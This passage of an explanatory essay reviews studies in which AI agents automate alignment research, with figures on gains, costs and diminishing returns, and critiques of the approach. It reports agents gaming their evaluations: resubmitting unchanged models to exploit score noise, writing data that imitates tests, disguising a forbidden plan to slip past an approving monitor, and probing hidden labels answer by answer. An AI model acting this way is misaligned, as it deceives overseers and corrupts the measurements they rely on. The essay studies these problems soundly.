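(These counts add up to 1,660, but the paper's text gives a total of 1,601.) The agents achieved the most on the failure with the fewest attempts and the least on the failure with the most attempts. This supports the premise that problems in AI safety differ widely in difficulty, although the tests and models also differed between failures.

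A high score might mean only that a model had learned to pass those particular tests. The researchers therefore held back another test for each failure, and models trained with the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the response. The agents' methods made the models safer in these audits for almost every failure.

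The number of tests mattered a great deal, because a single test could make progress look faster than it was. In one run on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the agents had only one test score to improve, and they closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related test, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%.

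All ten winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions. For five failures, their instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check missed these losses because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while the agents closed 67%. Anthropic reports that six human ideas for reducing deception closed 20% of the gap on average, and the agents averaged 85% across several runs.

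The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers had one attempt per idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from refining ideas that people already had.

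Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while each human researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours. The $4 rate excludes the cost of the chips used to train the models.

The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise the score. Other agents wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved proposals. The researchers found these cases partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, so they may have missed agents that cheated without writing about it.

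### How early the gains came

If the easiest discoveries come first, most of the improvement should come early in each run. Chen and colleagues give scores over time for two longer runs, in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The agents worked on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the scores come from Petri audits. The table shows the best score so far and, in brackets, its share of the final score.

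| Time | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 (52%) | 4.2 (11%) |
| End of first day | 17.1 (79%) | 20.2 (52%) |
| Third day | 18.3 (84%) | 38.7 (100%) |
| End of week | 21.6 (100%) | 38.7 (100%) |

On the GLM model, the agents made half of their progress in about the first 1% of the time. After that, their results improved roughly logarithmically overall, by about 1.7 points per doubling of time between the second hour and the end of the first day, and 1.6 points per doubling over the rest of the week. The later gains were uneven, with little improvement on the second and third days and more afterwards.

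The Qwen run began slowly. Its gain from each doubling of time was more than twice as large after the first day, but none of the last 112 submissions improved on the best earlier result.

The shorter runs were also mixed, with early work the most productive in only some of them. On sycophancy, the first 150 of the 221 methods produced 88% of the final gain. On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to beat the human idea that closed 10% of the gap, so after 30% of the maximum time they had made at most 15% of their eventual progress.

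The agents kept raising their test scores after audit results had almost stopped improving, so the later gains may also have been worth less. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits for two failures, prompt injection and deception, on four methods from different places in the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On prompt injection, the lowest-ranked of the four methods scored 7.8, a mid-ranked one 2.5 and the top-ranked one 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7, a difference small enough to be chance.

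Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The tests may be unable to encourage further improvement in general behaviour, or models this small may already be about as safe as a short training run can make them. Returns may also be logarithmic, so steady progress looks flat on an ordinary chart. Eight audited methods are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why progress can slow before ideas run out

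A chart of the best score so far will usually flatten even if good ideas are as plentiful at the end as at the beginning. Suppose a group tries ideas at random, and every idea has the same chance of being good. The first attempt is automatically a record. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. The expected number of records in n attempts is

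1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of records is about 2.9 in 10 attempts, 5.2 in 100 and 5.9 in 200. The second hundred attempts add only 0.7 of a record on average, even though the supply of ideas has not been depleted. Of the records expected in 100 attempts, 56% come in the first 10 attempts and 74% in the first 25. Finding that most improvements came early is therefore weak evidence that the easy ideas were found first.

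The size of each improvement depends on how the scores are distributed. If the distribution is exponential, the fraction of attempts reaching a given score that also beat it by at least one point is the same for every score. The expected best score is then the average score multiplied by the sum above, so it rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Cotton-Barratt's model has the same curve, but progress there slows because researchers have already solved the easier problems, whereas here it slows because each new idea has a higher score to beat.

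The agents read one another's results and built on the best ones, so their attempts were not independent. Later methods tended to score higher, but some record scores were probably luck, since an unchanged model gets a slightly different score each time. The agents that resubmitted the same model took advantage of this variation.

Changing which kinds of ideas the agents try is a better test of whether ideas have run out. In the original run on sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique. Chen and colleagues repeated the run but approved a proposal only if another AI model rated it surprising enough. The new run beat the original on the test scores, though its winning method did worse in the Petri audits. With the same change, the run on power seeking matched the original score and did much better in the audits. The original agents had therefore left some good ideas untried.

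Restricting the available tools also had a large effect. When agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the sycophancy gap, even though they proposed more methods than in any other run in the comparison. When they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. The agents in the first run had reached the limit of supervised fine-tuning, but someone who saw only that run might have concluded that the problem itself was nearly hopeless.

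In the week-long runs, the rules held scores down. One method for the GLM model scored 48.0, more than twice the eventual winner's score, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. The agents easily found ways to make the model more cautious, but had much more trouble making it safer without making it less helpful.

### A weak teacher for a stronger student

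The earlier of the two studies took on a problem closer to the one that worries critics of current methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents it as work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a model eight times as large in place of the more capable system. The small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the larger one had to learn from those judgements. The score was

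performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would take the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

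Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing.

These figures do not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the task, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The study is better evidence that people can now buy a lot of research effort on this kind of problem for little money.

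The agents did much better when each started with a different broad direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, which resembles the complaint that a growing field explores fewer ideas. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents human ideas to start from, even when each of the five agents on a team received a different one. Within about 20 methods, those teams were exploring no more widely than the others. This may be because the human ideas were detailed proposals. When Wen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, the agents made much less progress than with vague directions.

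Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers, but the agents found ways around this that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score went up. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers applied the second method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had adapted it poorly, but also observed that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

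Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, the agent was working directly to improve results on the audit that produced these figures, so the comparison may overstate how well it did.

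### Multiplying a small field

If agents can do alignment research this cheaply, the field's small size may soon matter less. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it. He worries most about AI systems speeding up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on people.

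Carlsmith recommends aiming first for AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research as well as the best human experts. He reasons that if people can align a superintelligent system by themselves, they can also align a less capable AI researcher, which could then help with the rest. People who could not solve the whole problem might still manage this first step.

The logarithmic law gives a rough idea of what such labour could be worth. If AI agents raised the field's cumulative effort a hundredfold, progress would increase by

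k × ln(100) = 4.6k

A field whose cumulative effort grows by 22% a year gains about 0.2k each year, so it would take 23 years to make the same progress. Under a square-root law, a hundredfold rise in effort would multiply total progress by ten.

At Wen and colleagues' rate of $22 an hour, 2,000 hours of an agent's work costs $44,000. If this counts as a full researcher-year and the field has accumulated 3,000 researcher-years, the first tenfold increase in cumulative effort would cost about $1.2 billion and yield a gain of 2.3k. The second would cost about $12 billion for the same gain. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 would buy about 8,000 researcher-years of agent work, for a gain of 1.3k.

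But after a hundredfold increase, each further researcher-year of the same kind would add only a hundredth as much as before. To keep the advantages of a small field, people would then have to find work that agents cannot do.

The calculation also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's time in every kind of alignment research. Carlsmith does not expect this to hold. He thinks the easiest work to automate is work in which people only need to check whether a number went up, followed by experiments and mathematics, which scientists have long experience of judging. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Work that has to happen in sequence, as in Soares's model, would also gain little from more agents.

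Carlsmith points out that AI developers often need many examples of good work, and experts to give feedback, before they can automate a task. Alignment is a young field and has few of either. Its lack of earlier work is supposed to leave easy discoveries for human newcomers, but it also makes AI systems harder to train for alignment research.

### Telling good research from bad

Both Anthropic studies used problems that a computer could score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research can't be scored this way, and that people make systematic errors when they judge it. They are most concerned that honest agents will produce a convincing but flawed case that a system is safe, and that nobody will notice the errors. They distinguish this from agents deliberately sabotaging the research,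 and from a failure to find any solution, where people at least know that they have failed.

Human researchers also make such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from agents. If developers train agents to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The mistakes may look unfamiliar, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error, the chance that they all miss it is 0.03%. If the reviewers are five copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the chance remains 20%.

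More effort could make this problem worse if sound discoveries have diminishing returns while errors grow in proportion to the number of proposals. Suppose agents produce 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound, and reviewers accept all the sound ones and 2% of the rest. Of the 69 proposals they accept, 72% are sound. Now suppose the agents produce 100,000 proposals, and each tenfold increase adds another 50 sound ones. Reviewers accept the 150 sound proposals along with about 2,000 unsound ones, so only 7% of what they accept is sound. They would also need 50 researcher-years to spend an hour on each proposal.

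On this view, the field is short of good judgement, and making experiments easier to run relieves only part of the shortage. Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on experiments and 40% on choosing questions and deciding what to believe. If agents do the experiments a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.5 times as fast. If the field's effective cumulative effort also rose 2.5-fold instead of a hundredfold, the field would gain 0.9k instead of 4.6k.

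Wen and colleagues partly agree. They think designing good evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. But they doubt that agents need much research taste, a sense of which ideas are promising, because trying many different ideas may work just as well. They also spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. Checking was easier because the agents' ideas were still understandable, which Wen and colleagues expect to change if developers reward agents only for results.

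Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot begin until someone has found a failure and built a test for it. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. An agent can run up to 96 half-hour trials in two days, but only ten three-day trials in a month. Research on such failures could fall behind research on capabilities, where feedback often comes sooner.

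Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to be reliable at tasks that people cannot easily check. They see two main ways to do this. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the good behavior carrying over to other tasks. The other is to use AI systems to help people check the agents' work. Carlsmith hopes agents can do much of the experimental work needed to test and improve both approaches. For instance, researchers could plant errors in research papers and measure how many a reviewer finds with an AI assistant's help. Because this test covers only errors that people already know how to plant, a good result would not show how many unfamiliar errors the reviewer would miss.
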